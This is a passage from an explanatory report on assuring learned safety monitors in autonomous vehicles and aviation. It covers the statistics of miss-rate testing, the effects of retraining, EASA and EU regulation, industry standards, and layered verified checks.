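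Proofs are much harder to obtain for a learned monitor. Bensalem and colleagues report that formal methods for proving a network robust to small changes in its input can handle only a limited number of neurons or changing input values. Engineers could write rules about the activity of individual neurons, but Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can learn little from such rules about the safety of the whole system. The main evidence for a learned monitor's reliability therefore has to be statistical.

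If a monitor misses each hazard with probability p, the chance that it misses none in n independent hazardous cases is (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers look for the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore requires about 3,000 cases without a miss. One miss raises the total required to about 4,700 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 cases without a miss.

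Testing the component and the monitor separately takes far fewer cases than testing the whole system, but the resulting failure rates can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. About 3,000 hazardous situations without a failure would show that the component fails in fewer than one in 1,000. Another 300 without a miss would show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100. Multiplying these limits gives one accident in 100,000 after 3,300 tests, whereas testing the whole system for the same rate would take about 300,000.

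Engineers could avoid this assumption by testing the monitor on 300 of the component's own failures. But if the component fails once in 1,000 situations, they need about 300,000 situations to collect those failures. This approach therefore does not reduce the amount of testing unless they can find failures faster, for example through a directed search in a simulator.

The formula also requires independent cases, which consecutive video frames are not. Suppose engineers test a monitor on 3,000 frames from 60 hazards, each lasting five seconds at ten frames per second. A common correction estimates how many independent cases the frames are worth:

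$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of frames per hazard, and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on frames from the same hazard:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent cases | Highest plausible miss rate if no frame is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 118 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 5% |

If all the frames of a hazard give the same result, the test provides only as much evidence as 60 single images.

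Collecting enough separate hazards on the road is slow. If a car gets into one hazardous situation per 1,000 hours of driving, collecting 3,000 takes three million hours. Simulation is faster, but the evidence is only as good as the simulator.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes the statistical precision of evidence from its validity. A confidence interval describes how precise a measured rate is, but not whether the test covered the right conditions. For example, testing a monitor on 3,000 simulated dry-road hazards may give a precise miss rate that is wrong for wet roads, and testing it on another 30,000 dry-road hazards would not correct the error. The paper recommends combining such measurements with arguments that the tests represent real use, and updating both after the system enters service.

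### Retraining the component or the monitor

Retraining makes earlier evidence unreliable. Terrosi and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually change as little as possible and document every change, whereas machine-learning developers often retrain a network on new data. An engineer cannot tell from a list of changed weights how the network's behaviour has changed. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the component and the monitor together whenever the component changes.

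When only the component changes, some of the evidence may still be useful. In the example with easy and hard hazards, the monitor would still prevent 90 per cent of crashes from easy hazards and 20 per cent from hard ones, so engineers would only have to count how often the new component causes each type of hazard. This works if the hazards within each type stay equally difficult and the new component does not cause a type that nobody has tested.

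Retraining the monitor can change even the rates for each type. Suppose a monitor misses five of 3,000 test cases and the engineers add those five to its training data. A perfect score on the same 3,000 cases would be weak evidence, because the monitor's training included the five it had missed. The engineers need new cases for each test, and if they retrain every month and require 3,000 each time, that comes to 36,000 hazardous cases a year.

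Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the controller would make the loss of coverage worse. The controller would learn to avoid the situations that trigger alarms, but it would get no such signal from hazards the monitor misses.

### What regulators and standards ask for

In European aviation, specific requirements for learned components are still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The specifications, which EASA describes as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, cover systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual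 areas of aviation.

EASA has also published guidance that developers can use in the meantime. The 2024 issue of its concept paper covers machine learning that assists or cooperates with people, but EASA says the paper is not definitive guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a person present. Comments were due by 12 August.

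In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it expects developers to show that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, to test its robustness and to control which version is in use. They should also explain how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training and a way to override the system.

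*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that EASA's approach requires each machine-learning part to have its own operational design domain, which also guides the choice of training data. A learned monitor's domain would have to be wider than that of the component it checks. For example, the monitor for a runway detector meant for clear weather has to recognise fog reliably, so its training and test data must include fog.

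According to EASA's paper, an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may also not need formal qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related task without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. By the same reasoning, a learned monitor would need stronger evidence if it were the last safeguard than if a verified rule backed it up.

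Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Artificial Intelligence Act relies mainly on each sector's own legislation for cars, civil aviation and railways. But the Act applies its full requirements for high-risk systems directly to medical devices, which could include a learned monitor in an artificial pancreas. The requirements for AI used as a safety component in products apply from 2 August 2028.

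Of the industry standards that cover parts of this problem, ASTM F3269 is the closest to the Simplex architecture. Its 2021 edition, on run-time assurance for aircraft, describes how a trusted monitor and backup can limit the behaviour of a function too complex to assure by the usual methods. This supports using a monitor around a learned component, but if the monitor is itself learned, developers would first have to show that it can be trusted.

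To meet UL 4600, first published in 2020, developers of autonomous products must provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The standard does not prescribe a particular kind of monitor. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in 2024. In aviation, SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA described this standard as still in progress and planned to use it when specifying how developers can meet the paper's objectives.

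Voluntary guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) includes the objective that an autonomous system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would be one way to meet this objective. The club says that projects have applied its objectives, but it does not yet regard them as "proven through use".

### Different sensors, verified checks and several layers

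Giving the component and the monitor different sensors can make them less likely to fail together. In the fog example, a monitor whose sensor worked equally well in all weather would miss one in 100 of the component's failures, and the accident rate would fall from one in 2,000 to one in 100,000. But a real sensor may also work less well in fog, and different sensors do not prevent the loss of coverage that Terrosi and colleagues found. Engineers still have to test the monitor on the failures of the component it will supervise.

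Engineers can also put a simple verified check around the learned monitor. In the braking example, a written rule can use the measured gap and speed to trigger full braking at the last safe moment. The learned monitor can trigger the brakes earlier, for example when a pedestrian is about to step into the road, but it cannot override the rule. The rule still applies if the monitor misses a hazard, and a false alarm makes the car brake, which cannot cause a collision with the obstacle ahead.

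This arrangement protects the car only from hazards that the rule covers. If the rule was written for dry roads, the car depends on the learned monitor on wet ones. The learned monitor also adds its own false alarms to those of the rule, and these can cause a collision from behind. If the learned monitor were allowed to overrule the written rule when it classifies an alarm as false, its failure to detect a hazard could also disable the verified check.

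Learned monitors can compensate for one another's misses if they respond to different signs of danger. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the design domain, distribution and model scope monitors missed 77, 80 and 80 per cent of the network's errors. If their misses had been independent, about 49 per cent of the errors would have escaped all three. The actual figure was 52 per cent, so on these images their misses overlapped only slightly more than they would have by chance.

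But each monitor catches so few errors that engineers would need about 19 independent monitors like it to catch 99 per cent, and each would add false alarms. Dario and colleagues also note that some failures come from faults that do not appear in the input data. Adding more monitors that examine only the input would not catch these failures.
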